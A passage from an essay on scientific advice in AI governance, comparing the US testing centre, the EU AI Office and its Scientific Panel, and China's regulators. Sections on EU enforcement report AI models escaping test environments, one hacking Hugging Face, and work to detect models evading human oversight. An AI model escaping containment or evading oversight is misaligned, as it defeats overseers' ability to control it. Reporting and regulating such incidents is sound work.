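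The halt applies to reports on particular models. The centre still publishes guidance on methods, and NIST has asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on its draft about measuring "uplift", or how much a model increases what its users can do. Outsiders can therefore judge the centre's methods but not how well it applies them. When the Pentagon attacked Ashton Carter's paper on missile defence in 1984, other physicists could read the paper and defend it. Nobody outside government can do that for a secret assessment, and a minister who leaves out an inconvenient result is unlikely to be caught.

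In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

### Answering to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information. They would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited about six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions.

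Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the administration had asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The centre legally remained part of the Commerce Department, but the informal chain of command mattered more than the official one.

Critics fear that the White House will alter or hold back findings that embarrass technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Supporters of the change argue that the testers could gain prominence and perhaps more money if they worked closer to the president.

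The centre's distance from the president had left it with little influence, and moving closer could give its staff the kind of access that Jade Leung had to Britain's prime minister. But her institute kept publishing, whereas the White House had stopped the American centre's reports before its officials moved closer to the president. Their influence may have grown at a time when outsiders could no longer check it.

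The centre also has competition. In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI and report directly to him and his chief of staff. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge alongside the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the trade commission and the federal personnel office. He did not name anyone from the centre.

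### The President's science council

Trump has asked a different body, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, for a report on the risks of AI. Its members advise the president part-time. One of them is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's adviser on AI until he left the White House staff in early 2026 to join the council, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

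Sacks has warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models and hinder innovation. In July he called OpenAI and Anthropic a "duopoly" trying to eliminate competition from models that anyone can download, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. He may be right, and a council that heard only from people worried about AI would also be unbalanced. But investors in technology have a stake in how strictly the government regulates it. The White House apparently saw a past job at Anthropic as a reason to remove the head of the testing centre, yet it accepted a venture capitalist on the council that will assess the risks.

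The president himself asked for the council's advice, an advantage the centre lacks. The report's technical soundness will depend partly on whether council members see the centre's unpublished test results and whether the centre's researchers can correct the draft. Outsiders will struggle to judge the report unless the council publishes the evidence behind it.

### The bill to put the centre into law

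Congress has never written the centre's duties into law, so a president can rename, redirect or close it without congressional approval. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the AI Security and Innovation Act to change this, with support from both parties. In June 2026 the House science committee approved the bill unanimously. It would authorise $20 million a year, twice the centre's regular funding but only a third more than it had in 2026 with the loan.

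Obernolte thinks the centre will need about $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported him. According to Transformer, the proposal also conflicted with a House rule that stops bills from giving an agency more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was $20 million.

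The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote economic growth, and that aim may conflict with warning people about a profitable product. Some members have considered moving the centre to the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and experience with national security, or to the departments responsible for defence and diplomacy. A broader draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would keep the centre in the Commerce Department but let it license private auditors of AI models. The largest developers would have to hire an auditor but would not have to follow its advice.

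Permanent legal status might help the centre recruit people who want to stay. It would do less to increase their influence, because neither companies nor federal agencies would have to act on test results. Transformer supports the bill but doubts that money alone would give the centre enough authority. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker that also backed AI fellows in Congress.

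A law establishing the centre would not guarantee its survival. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by ending its funding, though the law that created the office was still in force. The centre would also need annual funding, a director whom the White House is willing to keep, and permission to publish.

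## The European Commission's AI Office

The European Union, unlike the United States, set its testers' duties in law before hiring most of the testers. The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, applies the Act's rules on the most capable models through its AI Office, set up two months earlier. Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents from developers, commission independent evaluations of their models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Britain's institute has more AI researchers but none of these powers.

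The Act set deadlines for the office but did not change the rules on whom the Commission could employ. The office had to recruit AI researchers the same way the Commission recruits people to work on fisheries or farm subsidies.

### Officials, temporary staff and contract staff

The Commission has three main kinds of employee, and they differ in how secure they are and how much they earn.

| | Permanent officials | Temporary staff | Contract staff |
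|---|---|---|---|
| How the Commission chooses them | Open competition across the EU | Selection for a particular job | Multiple-choice test, then an interview with the department |
| How long they can stay | Until retirement | Usually up to six years | One year at first, up to six in total at the AI Office |
| Pay | Official grades | Same grades as officials | Separate and generally lower scale |

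Permanent officials often move between subjects, as British generalists do. The other two categories of staff let a department hire people for a particular task. In mid-2026 the AI Office sought contract staff for about 40 jobs in 2027, if the budget allowed, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). The technology specialists among them would test models and help investigate companies. In EU employment law, these contracts are "for auxiliary tasks".

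The call described the skills sought far more precisely than the American centre's job notice, which accepted general software experience. It listed, for example, getting past a model's safeguards and protecting a model from theft. But the compulsory requirements had little to do with AI. Candidates had to be EU citizens, have a good command of one EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second, and pass the multiple-choice test. The Commission would consider only those who had also registered in a separate database.

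Contract staff at the AI Office can stay for up to six years. That is long enough to learn how to investigate a company, and far longer than the 12 months that Britain's institute asked its research director to commit to. But only the first year is guaranteed, and by the sixth year, when they know the most, contract staff have to get another kind of post or leave.

### Why hiring was slow

AI Office job postings in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000, according to Transformer, and EU staff pay little tax on their salaries. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said this would be good pay in almost any other sector but could not compete with what AI experts earn. Britain's institute can add an allowance to its salaries. The Commission's fixed pay scales leave little room for that, according to András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing.

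The citizenship rule shrinks an already small pool of candidates. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said that there were few AI experts with EU nationality, and that those in demand often moved to the United States or chose cities such as London and Paris over Brussels. EU institutions can hire other nationals when the work requires it, but the Commission has reason to be wary of doing so. In 2023 it chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, and she withdrew after criticism from politicians including President Emmanuel Macron of France.

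Managers also feel pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities. Baneth doubted that any formal rule required this and attributed it to "an implicit political desire" for diverse perspectives. Hiring staff from all 27 countries may make the office seem fairer, since it enforces a law in each of them. However, seeking balance lengthens a hiring process that already takes months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, said that some applicants took other jobs while they waited. At least two members of staff left for Britain's institute in 2025.

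It is unclear which rule did the most damage. Neither Britain nor the EU comes close to matching the companies' pay, so much of the difference between them probably comes from Britain's faster appointments and its freedom to hire technical staff from almost anywhere.

### The staff in 2026

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that the office had more than 140 staff. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, more than 40 worked in its AI safety unit, which supervises the most advanced models, and most of those had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The office had hoped to grow faster, from just over 125 staff in autumn 2025 to about 160 by the end of that year.

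Other counts of the safety unit are slightly lower. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on a Politico report, puts it at 37 people when enforcement began, and The Next Web at 36. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies, but that number is close enough to the others that it may describe the existing unit rather than new recruits. By any of these counts, the EU had fewer people supervising advanced models than Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, thought necessary. He had argued that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200.

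Outsiders cannot easily judge how good the staff are, because the Commission does not publish the names of junior employees. The backgrounds of a few staff members are known. Simon Möller, who leads work on AI safety, came from Google. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as a contractor, joined in early 2025 and has since left.

The office also uses outside experts. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had hired specialists, including METR, to help its regulators recognise signs that a model is evading human oversight. Earlier, in September 2024, the Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft a voluntary code of practice for AI companies. Contractors can start work without citizenship checks or a multiple-choice test, but the office may lose their knowledge when the contract ends unless permanent staff learn from them.

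### The search for a lead scientific adviser

The office's most senior scientific post, lead scientific adviser, stayed empty for more than two years. The Commission first looked for candidates among its own employees, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. It found nobody suitable inside the EU institutions and opened the search to outsiders, MLex reported in *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser*.

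The outside advertisement appeared in November 2024 and closed on 13 December. *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2024) lists EU citizenship and at least 15 years' professional experience as requirements, and estimates the basic salary at €13,500 to €15,000 a month. That is €162,000 to €180,000 a year, roughly the same as the £145,000 that Britain's institute pays its most senior researchers, so low pay was less of a handicap at this level. The experience rule probably did more harm, because it excluded anyone who started work after 2009, including many of the people who developed today's language models.

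Kroet reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that the post was still vacant in May 2025 despite "dozens of applications". It was also vacant in December 2025. The Commission announced on 31 July 2026 that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford. This was nearly 20 months after applications closed and two days before the office's enforcement powers took effect.

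Abate is an Italian citizen, so he met the citizenship rule even though he worked in Britain. He studies verification, which uses mathematics to check whether a system can ever do something its designers have forbidden. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes him as internationally recognised for work on the safety and control of AI-enabled systems. Much of his research concerns systems that behave partly at random, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. This research is relevant to AI, though testing a large language model is less exact than proving a theorem about a controller.

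### The head of the safety unit

The safety unit had no permanent head for its first 18 months, and Lucilla Sioli, who ran the whole AI Office, filled in. In December 2025 the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). He had worked on telecommunications, mobile roaming charges and the allocation of EU technology funding. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety, according to tportal.

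In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* (2024), Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argued against choosing the lead scientific adviser from inside the Commission. They wrote that the adviser would influence hiring and that good researchers would be reluctant to join an office without a well-qualified leader. They also thought the EU institutions almost certainly had no such scientist already, whereas Britain and the United States had hired people from DeepMind and OpenAI.

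The failed internal search suggests they were right about the shortage. Their prediction about recruitment has held up less well, since the safety unit hired Möller from Google, Jan Brauner from Oxford and Friederike Grosse-Holz from Britain's institute while both senior posts were empty. A famous scientist might have attracted more people like them, or persuaded some of those who left to stay.

An experienced official has other advantages. A fine has to survive a challenge in the EU's courts, so the office must collect evidence in the proper form, give the company a chance to respond, and convince the Commission's lawyers. Someone who worked on roaming charges has presumably seen how large companies resist EU rules. A professor would have to learn all this while managing about 40 people. Career officials also know which other departments are likely to object to a decision, and how to deal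 with those objections before they reach a commissioner.

The head of unit manages staff and cases, while the adviser judges the quality of the scientific evidence, so it seems sensible to give the first job to an official and the second to a scientist. The American centre had a similar division under Chris Fall. But for the first seven months of 2026, while the EU's unit prepared for enforcement, Delescluse had no lead scientist, so someone more junior would have had to tell him if the evidence in a case was weak.

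### How the Commission chose the Scientific Panel

The AI Act also requires the Commission to set up a panel of independent experts. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, almost a year after the call for applications opened. Most work at universities. They serve for two years and can be reappointed. Each needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as evaluating models, cyber attacks or measuring the computing power used in training.

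National quotas are only an informal pressure in the office's own hiring, but the law sets them for the panel. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the panel should have between one and three members from each of the 27 EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. At least four-fifths of the members must come from those countries. The Commission may leave a country out if it has no suitable candidate or if the panel would otherwise lack an important kind of expertise.

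Zenner (2025) wrote in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that member states had pressed the Commission to include the quotas. Zenner, who works for Voss, doubted that every small country had an expert ready for the job. He wanted the Commission to use the exceptions to the quotas and choose specialists who had tested advanced models outside the companies that developed them, because earlier expert groups had been full of AI generalists.

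The final list follows the quotas closely. According to the nationalities listed on the European Commission's website, 49 members come from the 30 countries, one more than the minimum of 48, and the other 11 come from elsewhere. Liechtenstein is the only one of the 30 without a member, while seven countries, including France, Germany and Poland, have the maximum of three.

Still, the panel includes several of the specialists Zenner hoped for, such as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*. The AI Office could not ordinarily have hired Bengio, because he is not an EU citizen. Panel members also do not have to take a pay cut or move to Brussels.

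### Conflicts of interest

From the day they apply until their term ends, panel members may not work for, or have a contract with, a company that provides AI systems or models. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) also required applicants to declare their jobs, consultancies and board seats over the previous five years, any research funding that they or their institution had received from an interested organisation, their larger investments, and relevant circumstances of close relatives. The Commission publishes the members' declarations and CVs, so outsiders can learn much more about them than about the AI Office's own staff.

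The rules leave some gaps. A former employee of an AI company can join as soon as the job ends. Miles Brundage, an American member, worked at OpenAI until 2024. Excluding people like him would have the same drawback as at the British and American testing centres. The main restriction concerns a member's own contracts. Members must declare any AI company funding of their university or institute, but the rules do not plainly forbid it.

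The panel's rules do less to make it independent of the Commission than of AI companies. The Commission selects the members, appoints the chair they recommend, and, after consulting the chair, picks who carries out each task. The AI Office provides half of the secretariat that manages the panel's conflicts of interest. In November 2026 the Commission's website still listed Abate as a panel member, although he was by then working for the AI Office, which the panel advises. The independence rule does not prevent this, because the Commission is not an AI company, but he could be asked to vote on a warning to his own colleagues.

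### The power to raise an alert

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or is capable enough to belong in the most strictly regulated group. Sending an alert requires a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The alert must state the facts and the reasons for concern. The Commission can then demand information from the developer, evaluate the model or require the developer to reduce the risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

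The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a company. For this, the member in charge of the task needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 people. The AI Office can refuse if it thinks the request is unnecessary or the data might leak, and only the members working on the task see what the company sends.

Members can prepare an alert without an invitation, an advantage few advisers in other countries have. Tizard had no such channel for his corrections in 1942. But the panel's members are paid only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so any who investigate a model on their own initiative are apparently unpaid for it. Assembling a majority of 31 busy professors may also take a while, which matters if a dangerous model is already in use.

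### The first months of enforcement

Within months, the panel had its first chance to influence a decision. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reported the three incidents involving its own models. Virkkunen called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss incidents like these, in which models act outside human control.

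The AI Office asked the largest companies that month for information about their use of outside testers and how they monitored models after release. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the office was following the panel's advice. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the incidents. It asked about every case in which a model had escaped its test environment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the panel contributed questions on this subject.

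ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen had admitted that the Commission had no overall view of the incidents and had learned of some from the press, even though the Act requires companies to report them. The questions were good because they asked for every case, and a handful of publicised cases is not enough to judge how common escapes are. The answers may still be incomplete, because Virkkunen said that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

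The panel therefore had some influence on what the office asked, but the office might have sent similar questions without it. The incidents had been in the news for months, and Virkkunen had chosen to hold the meeting. The Commission's November account mentions no formal alert. At their first in-person meeting, on 23 November, members were still deciding what to work on first.

Some of the most important questions are outside the panel's expertise. Several lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market, not those that companies are still testing. A Commission official told reporters that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Studying a model cannot settle whether the Act covers it, so an experienced official such as Delescluse may be more useful here than another scientist.

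### The envoy with access to every commissioner

The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, also takes advice on AI through less formal channels. In July 2026 the Commission made Jim Hagemann Snabe, a Danish business executive, its special envoy for industrial AI. He advises von der Leyen and Virkkunen, unpaid, until the end of March 2027. The Commission explained in *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* that it did not have expertise like his readily available on its staff.

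Snabe briefed all 27 commissioners on 4 September, according to 24 Chasa's *ЕС ще залага на изкуствен интелект, за да ускори икономическия растеж*, which cites Politico. He told them to worry less about winning the race to develop AI and more about using it in industries such as health care and manufacturing. A week earlier, one of the Commission's experts, whom it declined to name, had given the commissioners' chiefs of staff much the same message. Von der Leyen made a similar argument in her State of the Union speech that month.

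This looks like much greater influence than the panel has had, but von der Leyen may have agreed with Snabe before she appointed him. If she chose him for his views, she would naturally express them afterwards, whether or not he influenced her.

The conflict-of-interest rules for Snabe are also looser. He sits on the supervisory board of Siemens and agreed to suspend his seat on an advisory board at Google Cloud during his mandate, according to dpa-AFX's *EU-Kommission ernennt erstmals KI-Sonderbeauftragten*. The Commission said it had checked carefully for conflicts. Siemens sells AI systems to industry, so the panel's rule would probably have kept him out. A looser standard is easier to defend for an adviser on the use of AI than for someone who helps decide which companies have broken the law, but Snabe will still shape policy that affects both firms.

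The law gives the panel some protections that Snabe lacks. The panel must continue to exist whoever is president, and a majority of its members can raise a risk that commissioners would prefer not to discuss. Its independence and published declarations also make its advice harder to dismiss as lobbying. But the Act mostly leaves the AI Office to decide when to consult the panel, and the panel's advice reaches commissioners through that office, whereas Snabe could speak to all the commissioners in one morning. On the evidence so far, the legal right to give advice has got the experts heard on technical questions, while personal access has had more influence on the general direction of policy. An alert that the Commission did not want would be a better test of the panel's power.

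The first decision with serious consequences may be whether to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission could open investigations in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The panel can help establish how serious the escapes were and whether the companies should have foreseen them. The commissioners will also have to consider President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

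## China: technically trained leaders and academics who help draft AI rules

Engineers have held many of China's top posts for much of the past forty years, whereas scientists who advise Western governments often have to explain technical matters to people who have never worked in science. China is therefore a rough test of whether scientific advice works better when decision-makers have technical training.

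The Chinese Communist Party makes the most important decisions. Its Central Committee has about 200 full members. The 24-member Politburo and the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee rank above it. Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, has led all three since 2012.

### How many leaders have technical training

Li (2022), in *Chinese Technocrats 2.0*, counts as technocrats only leaders who trained in engineering or natural science and also worked in a technical profession, which excludes economists. By this definition, China had very few technocrats among its top leaders in 1982. Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader, pushed the party to promote engineers, and by 1997 they made up more than half of the Central Committee. Their share then fell for twenty years.

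| Year | Technocrats in the Politburo | Technocrats among full Central Committee members | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | – | 2% | Li |
| 2002 | 18 of 24 (75%) | 44.9% | Li |
| 2007 | 13 of 25 (52%) | 31.3% | Li |
| 2012 | 4 of 25 (16%) | 21.5% | Li |
| 2017 | 2 of 25 (8%) | 17.6% | Li |
| 2022 | 8 of 24 (33%) | 69 of 205 (34%) | MacroPolo |

The recovery in 2022 was real but smaller than the table suggests, because the last row uses a looser count from *Nanometers over GDP* (2023), by the research group MacroPolo. MacroPolo reports that the number of technocrats in the Politburo doubled in 2022, which implies there were four in 2017, but Li found two. Chatham House (2023) counted only five "prominent scientists" in the 2022 Politburo.

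As with British officials, the number of technically trained leaders depends on whether only degrees are counted. The East Asian Institute (2019) found that every member of the Standing Committee from 1997 to 2007 had studied engineering, as had two of the seven members (29%) since 2012. Li found one technocrat among the seven in 2012 and none in 2017. The difference is partly due to Xi, who studied engineering but whose later academic work was in management and law, according to *The Benefits of Technocracy in China* in Issues in Science and Technology.

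### What an old engineering degree is worth

Ding Xuexiang has been the only technocrat on the Standing Committee since 2022. He studied forging, the shaping of metal by hammering or pressing, from 1978 to 1982, and then spent 17 years at a materials research institute in Shanghai. His training, like that of science graduates in the British civil service, does not give him knowledge of current AI.

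The engineers who ran China around 2000 had mostly trained in hydropower, electrical engineering and geology, while many of the younger ones Xi has promoted trained in aerospace, nuclear technology or semiconductors. Few have worked on AI. An exception is Huai Jinpeng, a computer scientist who became education minister in 2021, according to MacroPolo's *The Return of The Technocrats in Chinese Politics* (2022). He was one of the seven officials who signed the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the country's first binding rules on generative AI.

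More active researchers have joined the Central Committee, where the number of academicians (members of China's two main scientific academies) doubled over a decade, from 15 in 2012, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why leading Chinese scientists are rising to the top* (2026). None of them sits in the more senior Politburo.

Xi also chose his technocrats mainly to build things. MacroPolo argues that provincial leaders now win promotion more by securing technologies such as advanced chips than by raising economic output. Leaders with that background may be more receptive to advice on developing AI than to advice on restricting it. Chen Gang of the East Asian Institute, quoted by Li, thinks their careers may "reinforce their belief in the crucial role of applied science and technology".

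Even on industrial questions, careful checking can matter more than a leader's degree. The city of Hefei set up a task force to investigate companies before investing in them, and it successfully backed the electric-car maker NIO. Wuhan's leaders lost billions to a fraudster who posed as a veteran chip executive. Someone with no knowledge of physics could have exposed him by checking his career.

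### How AI advice reaches the leadership

The Politburo holds a study session about every six weeks. One or more academics or think-tank researchers give a lecture, the members discuss it and Xi makes a speech. Sessions last about two hours, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk, and the general secretary decides which subjects are important enough for a session.

The Politburo has held two sessions on AI. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, gave the lecture at the first in October 2018, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI*. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture at the second in April 2025.

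It is hard to tell what either lecturer achieved. The fullest public account of the 2025 session is a report by the state news agency Xinhua, according to DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*. The report, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), summarises Xi's speech at length, but its only detail about Zheng's lecture is that he explained the subject and made suggestions. Xi's speech covered chips, taxation, schools and foreign aid, so his staff had probably written most of it before Zheng spoke. The speech matters because officials treat it as guidance. China's 2021 blockchain policy, for example, quoted a 2019 study session.

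China's legislature also hears lectures, and outsiders can read at least one of them. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* is a translation of a lecture that Tan Tieniu, a computer vision researcher and senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave to the legislature's standing committee. Readers who know the field can judge the accuracy of his advice, which they can't do for the Politburo lectures.

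Much of the detailed advice goes to ministries. The science ministry has a committee of AI governance experts, which published eight general principles in 2019 and ethical norms in 2021. But the ministry did not co-sign the binding rules on algorithms that followed. The industry ministry supervises a large technical think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. In 2019 the internet regulator asked an industry alliance led by the academy to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings made with AI. The alliance brought companies and universities together to draft technical requirements that previewed the later rules.

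Scholars also write their own draft laws. In 2023 the government said it would start work on a general AI law, and a team from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a full draft within months, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*. In April 2025 Xi was still telling officials to speed up AI legislation, so the draft had not yet led to a law.

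### How the internet regulator uses experts

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has written most of the country's binding AI rules. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argues that Xi Jinping sets the general direction but does not seem to have managed the details of AI policy, although he did manage the details of the pandemic lockdowns.

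According to Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has long experience of controlling online content but little in-house expertise in the technical and legal details of AI. It may consult more than a hundred outside experts on one regulation. Some give general comments, while others write parts of the text, occasionally as members of a formal drafting group. The officials in charge often turn to experts they already know, and the CAC does not always publish the experts' names. The draft then goes to the rest of the CAC, other ministries and the public, and then back to the ministries.

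Sheehan found good evidence that outsiders shaped the rules of 2021 and 2022. In September 2020 a magazine article, which drew on years of research by sociologists such as Sun Ping, described delivery riders running red lights to meet deadlines set by algorithms. After a public outcry, the CAC's 2021 rules required companies to protect workers whose schedules are set by algorithms. Advisers who had worked on the rules told Sheehan that the article had prompted this requirement.

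Companies also influenced the rules. In May 2020 the technology company Tencent published a report proposing the neutral term "deep synthesis" to replace "deepfake". State media had never used the term before, so Sheehan could trace when it spread. In January 2022 the CAC put it in the title of its draft rules. The CAC also adopted Tencent's broad definition, so the rules covered more of the industry than rules on deepfakes alone would have.

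The sociologists could publish arguments for better rules for delivery riders, but riders who organised to demand them risked arrest. Police were detaining the leaders of riders' strikes while officials were adding protections for riders.

### From the draft to the final rules on generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five days after the CAC had finished its rules on deep synthesis. The CAC decided it needed new rules and on 11 April 2023 published a draft, which Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The public had until 10 May to comment. Seven agencies issued the final version in July, and it took effect on 15 August.

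The draft had a serious technical flaw. It required companies to guarantee that their training data and everything their models generated were true and accurate. Nobody can check the truth of millions of web pages, and language models sometimes produce false statements even when their data is good. A chatbot that was right 99% of the time and gave a million answers a day would break the rule 10,000 times a day, and no known method could have prevented all of those errors.

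| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Companies must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Security assessment | Required for every service offered to the public | Required for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Research and internal use | Unclear | Exempt if the public has no access |
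| Banned content | Company must stop the model repeating it within three months | Company must stop it, remove it and report it, with no three-month deadline |
| Building profiles of users from what they type | Forbidden | No explicit ban |
| Fines set by the rules themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases | None |

Some of these changes match what outsiders had asked for. Industry representatives and lawyers had doubted that anyone could guarantee accurate data, and seven Chinese scholars had proposed limiting the security assessment to services with real power over public opinion. Sun and Zeng (2023) described both positions in *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation* in June, before the final text came out, so hindsight could not have influenced which ones they chose.

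After the final version appeared, Sun and Zeng compared the texts in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. They write that several changes "appear attributable" to comments from legal experts, institutes attached to ministries, and companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at a Chinese firm, also say that the CAC substantially revised the text in response to public comments.

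The government also had its own reasons to relax the rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls 2022 to early 2025 China's "Catch-Up Era", when the government loosened its controls on technology to boost the economy. The CAC issued the final text jointly with other agencies, including the economic planning commission and the industry ministry, which want AI companies to grow. The CAC approved a version on 23 May, only 13 days after comments closed, and the other agencies may have asked for changes before or after that date.

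The pressure for growth explains why the rules became looser, but not each specific change. The new wording on data quality addresses a specific technical objection, which suggests that officials listened to someone who understood the problem. The narrower security assessment is weaker evidence of the scholars' influence. The CAC's earlier rules had already used power over public opinion as a test, so its officials could have returned to that wording without the scholars' help.

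In practice the CAC was stricter than the final text. It could delay accepting a company's registration until it was satisfied that the model was safe, so the registry worked almost like a licensing system. In October 2023 a standards body proposed tests requiring that less than 4% of a model's training data be objectionable and that more than 90% of its answers to sensitive questions be acceptable. Much of this concerned political censorship, but companies can measure and meet a limit on the error rate, unlike the demand for truth.

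### Warnings about severe risks

Official documents have included advice on the most serious dangers of AI only in general terms. The science ministry's expert committee wrote in 2021 that humans should keep control of AI and bear ultimate responsibility for it. Xi had asked in 2018 for AI that was safe, reliable and controllable. At the study session in April 2025 he went further and said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges". He called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies.

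The references to early warning and emergency response suggest that the government wants to prepare for accidents as well as control online content. But Xinhua's summary of the speech mentions no particular danger, such as a model that helps someone make a weapon or escapes human control. It also doesn't specify which organisation would give the warnings or what level of risk would trigger them. Most of the speech was about building up the industry. Zheng may have suggested the passage on risk, or officials may have written it before they invited him.

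Some prominent Chinese experts have also founded their own AI safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe its founding as a pivotal moment for the country's policy on frontier AI, though they expect it to face substantial challenges at home. Such a body could give ministers test results, as Britain's institute does, but it would need access to companies' models and officials willing to act on its findings.

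### Judging influence in a closed system

Historians can compare Lindemann's and Tizard's advice on bombing in 1942 because the British government kept the documents and later opened them. Researchers of Chinese AI policy depend on drafts, state media and interviews. Some Chinese scholars advertise their role in drafting a rule and may exaggerate it, while those whose advice failed have good reason to keep quiet.

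Chinese advisers on AI look more successful than they are because, according to Sheehan, few people in the debate challenge the party's ideology. He also says that officials will not consider a proposal that contradicts Xi's stated wishes. An expert can therefore influence how chatbots are regulated, but not whether the party should control what they say. Sheehan thinks the debate on AI has been unusually open because the subject is technical and new, and ministries have not yet had time to form fixed positions.

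The technical training of China's top leaders does not seem to have made much difference to how the CAC used experts. The CAC drafted the 2021 and 2022 rules under the Politburo with the fewest technocrats since 2002, by Li's figures, and the 2023 rules under one with at least twice as many. Each time it consulted outsiders, published a draft and revised it. A few rules under the same general secretary are not enough to be sure, but top leaders left most of the details to others, so their training had little chance to affect those details.

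Knowledge of AI would probably be more useful among the officials who deal with companies and read their comments. When CAC staff met representatives of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, to discuss its algorithms, they "displayed little understanding of the technical details", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Sheehan quotes. ByteDance's staff had to explain using metaphors and simple language. Officials in that position depend on the companies they regulate to tell them what is technically possible.

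## The June 2026 US export order on two Anthropic models

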